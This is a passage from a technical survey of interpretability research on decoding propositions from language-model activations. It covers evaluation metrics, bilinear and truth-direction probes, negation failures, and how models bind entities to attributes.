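Suppose there are six true propositions and a decoder produces six propositions, four of them true. The two lists together contain 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 different propositions, so the index is 4/8, or 0.5. The index reaches 1 only when the lists are identical, and each omission or false alarm lowers it. The list of recommendations with 1,000 false alarms would score 20/1,020, or about 0.02.

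The index doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a text describes Greg as a nurse in Italy who likes pizza, and Laura as a physicist in Peru who likes rice. The two names and six attributes make eight concepts.

| Decoder's mistake | Concepts found | Found attributes given to the right person | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two jobs | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Mistakes both jobs for other jobs | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
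| Gives every attribute to Greg | 8 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Swaps all the attributes | 8 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0/12 = 0 |

Swapping the jobs gives the same index as misreading them, but a researcher would have to fix the pairing in the first case and the job detector in the second. The decoder that swaps everything scores 0, as does one that finds no concepts at all. With separate scores for concepts and pairings, a researcher can distinguish these cases.

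A decoder that already finds the right concepts can get a Jaccard index well above zero with no useful information about how they are paired. When Feng and colleagues kept their concept detectors and replaced only the measure of binding with a random one, the index on the template texts was still 0.33, although exact-match accuracy, the share of texts for which the whole list is right, was 0%. For such a decoder, 0.33 is a fairer baseline than the near-zero score that they say random guesses among all the possible names and attributes would get.

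## Probes that take the proposition as an input

A single probe can test for many propositions if its user supplies the proposition as a second input, alongside the activation. If each probe instead had its proposition built in, ten thousand propositions about names and jobs would need ten thousand probes. Some researchers turn the proposition into a vector and compare it with the activations. Others have the language model read the statement, then classify the resulting activation as true or false.

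### Comparing a description with the activations

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed two small language models, BART and T5, to find out whether the models' activations track a changing situation. For instance, if a chest contains only a key, "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty, without mentioning the chest. Both models have an encoder that processes the whole text at once, so the activation at a word can reflect later words as well as earlier ones.

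Their probe has three parts:

- An embedder writes the proposition as a sentence, such as "the chest is open", runs it through the same encoder and averages the activations of its tokens. This gives a description vector d.
- A localiser finds the tokens in the text that mention the chest and averages their activations into a vector a. For a relation, it averages the mentions of both things.
- A classifier combines the two vectors into a score.

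score = dᵀWa + c

W is a grid of learned weights, one for each pair of a number in d and a number in a. The probe multiplies the two numbers in each pair by each other and by their weight, then adds up the results and a constant c to get a score. The answers *true*, *false* and *unknown* each have their own W and c, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score.

This kind of probe is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. For any one proposition, dᵀW is a list of weights for the numbers in a, so the bilinear probe turns a description into a linear probe. With 5,120 numbers in each vector, the three grids would have about 79 million weights, more than the 51 million in ten thousand separate linear probes. But the bilinear probe stays the same size even for a million propositions, and every training example helps set the same weights.

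The earlier proof about additive codes still applies, because the probe is linear in the activation for any fixed proposition. The localiser offers a way around it. To test whether Greg is a nurse, the probe uses only the tokens for Greg, where the encoder may already have added information about his job. But the researcher then has to use the text to find those tokens.

### Beakers and text adventures

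Li, Nye and Andreas used two collections of text, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text describes the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The probe has to recover each beaker's final contents. Since none of the contents are unknown, a simpler version of the probe picks the description that best matches each beaker's activations. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. Its propositions cover properties, such as whether a door is locked, and relations, such as whether a key is in a drawer.

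The table gives the share of beakers (or of objects and pairs of objects) for which every answer was right, and the share of texts for which the whole situation was right.

| Method | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, objects and pairs | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
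| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the commonest final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

In Alchemy, the probe on BART was right for 55% of the beakers whose contents had changed. Assuming that nothing changed is wrong for all of these beakers, so the activations must reflect some effects of the instructions, even though the overall accuracy of 75% looks like a small improvement on that assumption. The activations may contain more than the linear probe could extract, since a BART decoder trained to write out the whole situation from the same activations was right 53.5% of the time. Such a decoder is powerful enough to do some of the reasoning itself, though it scored 0% on an untrained encoder.

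The TextWorld probe was worst at compass directions between rooms, with an error rate of 11.8%, against 1.2% for whether one thing was in another. Li, Nye and Andreas suggest that the clues to a room's location are spread over longer stretches of text. The averaging may also contribute, because the localiser produces the same vector for "the kitchen is east of the bedroom" and "the bedroom is east of the kitchen", so only the description can distinguish them.

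They also edited the activations. They took one text that emptied the first beaker and another that emptied the second, and copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first. The resulting mixture, which no real text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was compatible with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

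Li, Nye and Andreas tested the probe on new texts, including TextWorld texts from nine game worlds it hadn't seen, but they report no test on propositions left out of training. Their results show that one probe can handle many familiar propositions, which avoids training a separate probe for each, but not that describing a new proposition produces a good probe for it.

The form of the description matters. Replacing the encoded sentence with a plain list of numbers for the beaker's position and the amount of each colour, passed through a small trained network, lowered BART's score on beakers from 75.0% to 45.7%. Much of the score seems to depend on the language model's own encoding of the sentence.

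### When a description is enough

An older experiment on brain scans did test targets that were absent from training. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) used scans of nine people thinking about 60 objects, such as a bear or a truck. Online workers had answered 218 questions about each object, including "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?".

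The decoder first predicts the answers to all the questions from a scan, then picks the noun whose actual answers are closest to the prediction. A noun's list of answers is its semantic output code. Because the first step is trained to predict answers instead of nouns, the decoder can identify a noun even if its training data included no scans for that noun, provided that someone has answered the questions about it.

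Palatucci and colleagues trained the decoder on 58 nouns and had it choose which of the remaining two matched a scan. It was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they replaced the workers' answers with statistics on which words occur together in text, accuracy fell to 69.7%. They also tested it on a list of 941 candidates, where the right noun came first in 26 of 540 attempts. Chance would give fewer than one. Many of the mistakes were close, such as *jeep* for *truck*.

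The decoder did less well in a different test, where the candidates were the 59 training nouns and the one new noun. It ranked the new noun first only 12 times in 540, and chance would give 9. Palatucci and colleagues say the decoder is undoubtedly biased towards the properties of the nouns it was trained on. A decoder can therefore choose well between two new targets and still rarely rank a new target above familiar ones.

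The method works only if the new target has a description that no other target shares, and the training examples are sufficient for learning each property. The predicted description must also be closer to the right target's description than to any other, so there is less room for error when other targets have similar descriptions.

This last condition becomes harder to meet as the list of candidates grows. Let R be the share of all targets that lie within some distance of the prediction. If someone draws n rivals at random, the chance that at least one lies within that distance is

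1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

When R is 1%, the chance is 10% for ten rivals, 63% for a hundred and nearly 100% for a thousand. Predictions must therefore be more accurate when the list is longer, for much the same reason that longer lists produce more false alarms.

Each proposition needs a unique description, so a bare list of concepts is not enough, because the same list would fit both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The descriptions that Li, Nye and Andreas used average the encoder's activations over a sentence's tokens. These two sentences have the same tokens, so their averages differ only if the encoder changes a word's activation according to its role or position, which means the description must already contain the structure that the probe needs.

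### Letting the model read the statement

With a truth direction, the language model reads a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and a linear probe classifies the activation at the end as true or false. The model interprets the sentence, so the probe needs no separate description of the proposition and can take any statement.

Marks and Tegmark chose where to probe by swapping activations. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Swaps at the end of the statement moved the model's answer towards TRUE. This position comes after the whole statement, so they trained their probes there.

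The probes transferred well between topics. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of two numbers' sizes were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. Probing worked better than giving the models a few labelled examples and asking them to continue.

Truth also differs from likelihood in these models. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives France the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. This helps explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely and unlikely text detected truth poorly. They acknowledge that, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they cannot separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

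### The problem with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already found that such probes could fail badly on negation. They rebuilt an earlier set of small neural-network probes for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Depending on the layer, the probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of their training, but only 37–41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

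A probe that ignored the negation completely would be right about 18% of the time, so these probes weren't simply ignoring it, but they were still right less than half the time. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that coincides with truth in the training data.

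Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

activation = μ + t·G + t·p·P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. The product tp is 1 whenever the city and country belong together, so P tracks this match whether or not the sentence contains "not".

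Suppose a difference-in-means probe learns only from affirmative statements. In these p is always 1, so the probe's direction is G + P (up to a scale factor). If G and P are at right angles, its score after subtracting the topic average is

score = t·|G|² + t·p·|P|²

The table uses invented lengths for two layers of a network. In the early layer, |G|² is 1 and |P|² is 4. In the later layer, |G|² is 4 and |P|² is 1.

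| Statement | True? | Do city and country match? | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | 3 | −3 |

Tests that use only affirmative statements can't distinguish the two layers. On negated statements, the early probe labels true statements false and false statements true, while the later probe labels them all correctly. If the two directions were equally strong, the probe would give every negated statement a score of zero.

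Negation is difficult for the same reason as pairing names with jobs. A statement's truth depends on both whether the places match and whether there is a "not", and neither fact alone determines it. If the activation were just a sum of separate contributions from each fact, the earlier proof would rule out any linear probe for truth. G exists, so the network has combined the two facts.

Bürger and colleagues learned both directions together from affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of training, G was accurate for both kinds of statement in LLaMA3-8B, while P got nearly all the negated ones wrong. A classifier using both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. For lies the model itself told in more realistic scenarios, the forum summary of *Truth is Universal* gives the classifier's accuracy as 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression, while the published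 version gives 94% for the classifier. Logistic regression did about as well when only the topics were new, so the classifier's main benefit was in transfer to new types of statement.

In the discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader of the summary asked whether G might combine narrower features that would stop varying together in some new setting, such as French text. The reply was that this was possible, since nobody can test every setting.

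The balance between the directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and G about 0.1. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers G explained the larger share. P's larger share in early layers fits the reversed scores on negated statements there. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the network's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements began as opposites, then were at right angles, and finally aligned.

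A reversed probe can also resemble the model's own mistakes. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Probes trained on negated statements classified them perfectly even in the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus. But OLMo 2's answers only weakly separated true negated statements from false ones, and Apertus's answers tended to rank the false ones above the true ones. Probes trained on simple statements also ranked false negated statements above true ones in both models. Post-training corrected the answers, while the probes trained on negated statements stayed perfect. The base models may have been answering from something like P, although the study didn't check whether the answers and the probe's scores agreed statement by statement.

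### Other logical forms and context

Bürger and colleagues found that G also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or", though its training data included neither kind. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reported similar transfer, which was better in more capable models. In Mistral-7B, the probes transferred to negated statements on four topics but barely on a fifth, a set called *facts*.

Success with "and" and "or" is weaker evidence than success with "not". A linear probe could handle "and" and "or" by adding up how true the two halves are and comparing the total with a threshold, set higher for "and" than for "or", but addition alone cannot handle negation.

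Probes have more trouble with longer calculations. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on whether sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" were correct. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, where guessing scores 0.5. More varied training can help. According to Poulis and colleagues' review, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained on a single task failed on others but improved when trained on more than 40 datasets.

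The text around a statement also affects how well probes work. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions in the two formats were almost at right angles, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers when the question was added. However, adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic transfer better to facts. On simple, negated and joined statements, scores rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-operation sums, and probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly without the question, reached 0.96.

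Most of these studies test general knowledge, whereas the truth of "Greg is a nurse" depends on the story. To query a story, someone would have to add the statement to the end of it, and this works only if the truth direction responds to the story. Some evidence suggests that it can. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues (2025) in which adding a premise before a statement shifted the probe's output for that statement.

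### What the user still has to supply

Testing a statement with a truth direction requires the model to read it, which may change what the model represents. When a model reads "37 + 15 = 52", it may do the calculation only because the statement is there, so the probe's output doesn't show that the model represented the sum beforehand. In Chalmers's terms, reading the statement may turn a dispositional attitude into an occurrent one. The bilinear probe avoids this problem. Li, Nye and Andreas run the description through the encoder separately, which keeps it from affecting the activations they examine.

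Both methods are suited to querying, but they would produce too many false alarms if used for listing. Of the 4,260 candidate propositions for a text about two people, six are true. A probe that was 94% accurate on both true and false propositions would find five or six of the true ones, but it would also produce about 255 false alarms. Using a truth direction would also require running the model on all 4,260 statements. Language models trained to answer questions about activations can take less specific questions, but someone still has to supply those questions.

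The user also supplies the structure. "Greg is a nurse" already specifies who has which job, and the probe only judges the sentence as a whole. Even if its judgements are always right, they don't show how the activations connect Greg with nursing and Laura with physics. A decoder would need to read that connection to build the proposition itself.

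## How language models mark which concepts belong together

After reading "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", a language model can usually answer that Bob lives in Peru. The pairing is new to the model, so the answer can't come from its weights alone. Its activations must connect each person with the right country, which researchers call binding. A decoder that builds propositions from their parts has to recover these bindings, so which propositions it can decode depends on how the model stores them.

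### Labels added to words

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair a label and adds it to the activations of both members:

activation = f(word) + b(k)

Here f(word) is a vector for the word, and b(k) is a vector that labels the k-th pair. Names and countries each have their own versions of f and b. Alice and Laos carry label 1, and Bob and Peru carry label 2. To answer where Bob lives, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

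To test this, Feng and Steinhardt needed to change a word's label without changing the word. They averaged the activations of the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country. Because the countries varied at random, the word vectors roughly cancel, which leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference to Laos gives f(Laos) + b(2), the activation Laos would have had in the second pair. Subtracting it from Peru gives f(Peru) + b(1). If the proposal is right, the model should then answer that Alice lives in Peru.

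This test used LLaMA-30B and texts of the form "Alice lives in the capital city of France", with a question asking for the city. The last column gives the share of answers that still agreed with the original text.

| Labels exchanged | Alice, Bob | Laos, Peru | Alice should live in | Original answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Laos | 99–100% |
| Countries | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | Peru | 0–3% |
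| Names | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | Peru | 0–1% |
| Both | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Laos | 97–99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restored the original answers, so the edits hadn't simply damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The edits also changed answers that required further reasoning. In one test, the question listed which colour the resident of each city liked, then asked for one person's favourite colour. Swapping one set of labels cut the larger LLaMA-65B's agreement with the original text from 73–79% to 24–28%, and swapping both brought it back to 71–77%.

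The labels also work across different kinds of text. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the label differences and put them back, the model was right 88% of the time with three pairs. Accuracy was 80% with differences taken from texts about favourite fruits, 71% with differences from texts about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors, which is about the same as guessing. A decoder might therefore be able to use one test for matching labels across many relations, instead of learning each relation from scratch.

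However, Peru's activation doesn't have to contain any information about Bob. A linear probe could read *Peru* and *second pair* from it, but the decoder must then compare Peru's activation with those of the names. Comparing their labels requires a product of the two activations, which a linear probe can't compute, as the earlier proof showed.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They gave Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a list of lettered options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the activations at the end of the word "Negative" with those from a text in which the letters were exchanged. The word and its place in the list were the same in both texts, so its label should have been the same too. Yet the replacement almost completely switched the letters the model gave as answers. The activations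 at the option's text apparently contained its letter, and a decoder that only compared labels would miss this kind of binding.

### What order can and can't tell a decoder

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels behave more like numbers in a list, although arbitrary labels would also work as long as each pair had a different one. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B texts that listed the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z" and so on) and asked what one of the boxes contained. In the middle layers, the activations at the box's name in the question lined up along a single direction in the order the boxes had appeared in the text.

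Moving the first box's activation along this direction changed the answer. In one text, the seven objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Moving the activation one to six equal steps produced, in order, *stone*, *map*, *map*, *string*, *watch* and *meat*. The repeated *map* and missing *coat* suggest that each position in the list corresponds to a range along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or land in the wrong one.

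The direction tracks a box's order in the list rather than its distance from the start of the text. Dai and colleagues put filler words at the beginning, which moved the boxes to later token positions, but the boxes' values along the direction were almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler. This fits an earlier result from Feng and Steinhardt, who altered the model's position information so that the two names appeared to have traded places. The answers barely changed, which suggests that the model numbers the pairs as it reads and uses those numbers to answer.

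Order can mislead a decoder, though. Dai and colleagues also wrote texts in which the objects weren't in the boxes, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order values of objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original texts. A decoder that joined things with matching order would wrongly report that the apple is in Box E, even if it detected the parts first.

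### Pointers instead of finished facts

A label helps only if the model has some way to use it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 stories per experiment that the model answered correctly. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues found evidence for these steps:

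1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry their order numbers. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container.
2. In layers 33–38, the token *coffee* carries the numbers of its character and container, as well as its own number as the second drink.
3. By layer 34, copies of the numbers for Carla and the cup have reached the last token of the question. Attention matches them with the numbers at *coffee* and brings back *second drink*.
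4. In layers 52–56, the model uses that number to fetch the word *coffee*.

They call this pattern a lookback. The number at the last token acts as a pointer, which identifies where to find a piece of information without containing it.

One experiment distinguishes the pointer from the word it points to. In a second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. The model answered *tea* when they did this after layer 56, but *beer* when they did it anywhere between layers 34 and 52. *Beer* is the right answer in neither story. At those earlier layers they had copied the pointer *first drink*, and the first drink in the original story was Bob's beer.

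A decoder therefore has to read from the right token at the right layer. Between layers 33 and 38, the drink's token links it to a character and a container, but only by number, so the decoder must also determine which character is number two, for example. At the last token, it may read a pointer at one layer and a drink at another.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that working this way is useful because the model processes the story before it receives any questions. It can store the parts of many possible answers and combine them when a question requires it. If so, the model may not represent a complete proposition until a question asks about it.

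The stories about who can see whom give some support for this. When a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model can conclude that Bob knows what is in the cup. Editing the activations of that sentence changed the answer about an observer's belief only when the edit was made between layers 10 and 23. After layer 31, the tokens of the question and answer held the information that determined the answer. A decoder that read only the story might find the cup, the coffee and the fact that Bob was watching, but no complete proposition about what Bob believes. This would be a problem especially for listing propositions, because a query can prompt the model to put the parts together.

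### Long lists and long texts

The experiments by Feng and Steinhardt and by Prakash and colleagues used only two or three groups of things, so nearly every group was at the beginning or end of the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that the order code becomes unreliable in the middle.

Their method uses two texts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
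- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first text, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer shows what the activation contained.

| What the activation identifies | New answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The second group | jam | Joe and jam come second in the first text |
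| Ann | ale | Ann loves ale in the first text |
| The word *pie* | pie | The activation points straight at the answer |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer for groups at either end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from groups near the expected one, which suggests that the positional signal there was approximate. The other two mechanisms were more precise and made up for this when they pointed to the right group. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

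Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, which explains why a model would use the reflexive mechanism even though a model that can point to *pie* seems to have the answer already. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at *tea* can include information about Tim, but the activation at *Tim* can't include anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can copy a pointer to *Tim* into the activation at *tea* and later follow it back. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this was a pointer by copying an activation from a second text, whose answer, *cod*, did not appear in the first. When they copied it into the first text before retrieval, the model did not answer *cod*, because there was no such word to point to. The model did answer *cod* when they copied the activation one layer later.

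They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w₁ · bell(i; p, σ) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

The positional mechanism contributes a bell curve centred on group p, with a width σ that depends on p. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add a bonus to one group, l or r. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour, and w₂ and w₃ vary with the position of the group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

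Linear probes, like the positional mechanism, had trouble with the middle groups. They easily distinguished the first and last groups from the rest, but the activations of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. A decoder that relied on order would therefore tend to give people in the middle of a long list their neighbours' attributes, even when the model answered correctly. It would do better if it also used the lexical information. In Gemma-2-2B this information is in the tokens of the bound words at layers 12–19, while the reflexive pointers are at layers 6–12, so a decoder that reads only one layer may miss part of the binding. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also treats order and word identity as separate signals, and recovers a subspace for each from the vectors that attention compares.

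The number of groups seems to matter more than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler to the length of the 20-group texts, the results changed little. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long inputs. A decoder may have little binding information to read in such long texts.

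### Several relations at once

A single label can connect a person with a place, but it doesn't distinguish the city where someone was born from the one where they live. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied short narratives in which each of three people or objects has four relations. One of them contains these facts:

| | Born in | Lives in | Loves | Dislikes |
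|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a linear regression on the activation at a city's token could recover the city's row and column (row 2, column 3 for Chicago) almost perfectly, using only two to five directions. Plotted along the best two directions, the activations formed a rough grid. Dai and colleagues call each position in this grid a cell.

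They tested whether the models use these cells with prompts such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the model should answer with the city where Jose lives. It has to get the relation from the example and the person from the name *Jose*. Shifting the example's activation by one column lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the city in the next column. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions also reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

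The column number is more than a count of words. When Dai and colleagues reordered the relations for the second and third people, a regression trained on either ordering still predicted the numbers in the other fairly well (R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). Relations with similar meanings, such as *works as* and *serves as*, also had similar codes. That could help a decoder recognise the relation, but may make near-synonyms hard to separate.

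Of the codes described so far, this one is closest to a whole proposition, because the token *Chicago* also identifies a person and a relation. In a separate test with Tulu-2-13B, the method was used to identify whether the word *female* in a text referred to a nurse or a CEO. It was right 94% of the time even when the answer went against the stereotype, compared with about 83% for the earlier method of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt.

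The grid would be harder to use on unfamiliar subjects. A regression trained on one domain, such as cities, often worked poorly on another, such as jobs. Adding the average difference between the two domains for the same cell improved the results, but calculating that difference requires texts from the new domain with the cells already labelled. Dai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the difference may itself contain some of the row and column information. On a collection of real documents, their regression worked better the more a document resembled its training texts.

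It is also unclear what happens when two relations connect the same pair. In these narratives, each city or job belongs to exactly one cell. The grid might handle "Greg supervises Laura. Greg dislikes Laura." because each mention of Laura could have its own cell. But "Greg supervises and dislikes Laura" mentions her only once, and a single point in the grid can't be in two cells. The simpler label code doesn't solve this either. Feng and Steinhardt showed that a shared label can group three things, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts", but giving Greg and Laura the same label doesn't specify either relation between them.

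### Reversed roles

In most of these experiments, the types of things involved determine their roles. For example, once a decoder has correctly grouped a person with Peru, it's clear which one lives in the other. But grouping alone can't distinguish "The doctor treated the lawyer" from "The lawyer treated the doctor". The grid partly addresses this, since one of its domains consists of people and their spouses, children, teachers and bosses. If Jack is in Eric's row and the *taught by* column, then Jack taught Eric and not the reverse. But Dai and colleagues leave open how the code changes when a person who was the subject of one statement becomes the object of another.

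*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests reversed roles by varying whether the doctor or the lawyer does the treating and which of them comes first in the sentence. A probe compares the probabilities of *doctor* and *lawyer* as the one doing the treating, and a positive score means that *doctor* has the higher probability.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
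| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The sign of the score follows the role, not the word order, so in this case the model's internal state contains more than the order in which the two people appear. However, one set of four sentences is weak evidence, and the scores are biased towards the doctor. They strongly favour the doctor when the doctor gives the treatment, but only weakly favour the lawyer when the roles are reversed. The study removes this bias by comparing the sentences in pairs when it scores binding. A decoder monitoring ordinary text would have only one of the four sentences, so a score close to zero would be unreliable until the bias had been estimated from other examples.

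## Propositional probes: detect the concepts, then join them

If a language model labels the words that belong together, a decoder can use those labels to build propositions. Feng and colleagues built such a decoder, called a propositional probe, for the 40-layer model Tulu-2-13B. The probe first finds every name, country, job and food in the activations, then joins each country, job and food to the best-matching name. It outputs a list of propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and WorksAs(Carol, secretary), without anyone having to specify them beforehand.

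### Detecting the concepts

Four linear probes detect the concepts, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each of these domain probes reads the activation at one token in layer 20. It outputs a value from its list, or a null value if the token represents nothing on the list.

The country probe has one direction for each of its 16 countries:

direction for Peru = average activation for Peru − average over all 16 countries

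To classify a token, the probe takes the dot product of the token's activation with each country's direction, as an ordinary linear probe does, and outputs the country with the highest score. If the highest score is below a threshold, it outputs null. This extends the difference-in-means probe from two classes to many.

The training data were 512 texts made by filling in a template with random facts about two people ("Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan." and so on). Feng and colleagues knew which countries each text mentioned, but they still had to find out which activations carried that information. They used pairs of texts that differ in one fact, such as whether Greg lives in Singapore or Switzerland. Let M be the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers when the model has to name Greg's country. For every token and layer, they estimated

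contribution = (Z′ − Z) · ∇M

Z and Z′ are the activations in the two texts, and the gradient ∇M measures how much a small change to each number in Z would change M. The contribution is large where the activations differ and the answer is sensitive to the difference. The contribution was largest at the word itself, in the middle layers, so the probes use activations from layer 20. The foods on the list all take two tokens, and the information was at the second token.

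### Finding the directions that carry binding

The second step needs a measure that is high for a name and a country with matching labels, whatever the words are. Feng and colleagues assumed that a matrix H provides one, so that

b(name)ᵀ H b(country)

is high only when the two binding vectors belong to the same pair.

To find H, Feng and colleagues removed the binding from a text and searched for changes that would restore it. A more obvious method is to collect many pairs of activations, mark which ones belong together, and fit a bilinear probe, but they argued that this can only capture the binding vectors that occur in the training texts. Their training texts were simple and their test texts varied, so they wanted a method that would pick up structure in the model itself.

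The search used texts like "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in", with random names and countries.

1. **Erase the binding.** Adding half the average difference between the two names' labels to John and subtracting half from Mary gives both names the same label, midway between the originals. The same edit gives both countries one label. The model can no longer tell who lives where.
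2. **Perturb the activations.** Add a vector x to John and subtract it from Mary. Add a vector y to Spain and subtract it from Singapore.
3. **Measure the binding strength.** F(x, y) is the probability that the model gives the right country, averaged over questions about both people and over 20 texts. With no perturbation, F is 0.5.
4. **Take the mixed second derivative.** H = ∇x∇yF, calculated at x = y = 0. Each entry describes how one number in x and one number in y jointly affect F.
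5. **Factor the result.** Singular value decomposition writes H as USVᵀ. The columns of U are directions for names, the columns of V are the matching directions for countries, and S lists the strength of each match. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest.

The derivative has to be a mixed one because neither perturbation can restore the binding alone. If only x changes, the names have different labels again but the countries still share one, so the model has to guess and F stays at 0.5. The same holds if only y changes. Close to zero, then,

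F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

Suppose that only the first number in each vector matters and F = 0.5 + 0.1·x₁y₁. Setting x₁ and y₁ to 1 raises F to 0.6, which partly restores the original pairs. Setting them to 1 and −1 lowers F to 0.4, so the model now leans towards putting John in Singapore. In this example, H has a single non-zero entry, 0.1, which identifies the pair of numbers that carries the binding, whereas the real H has about 26 million entries.

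From this factoring comes the measure that joins concepts:

d(Zs, Zt) = Zsᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zt

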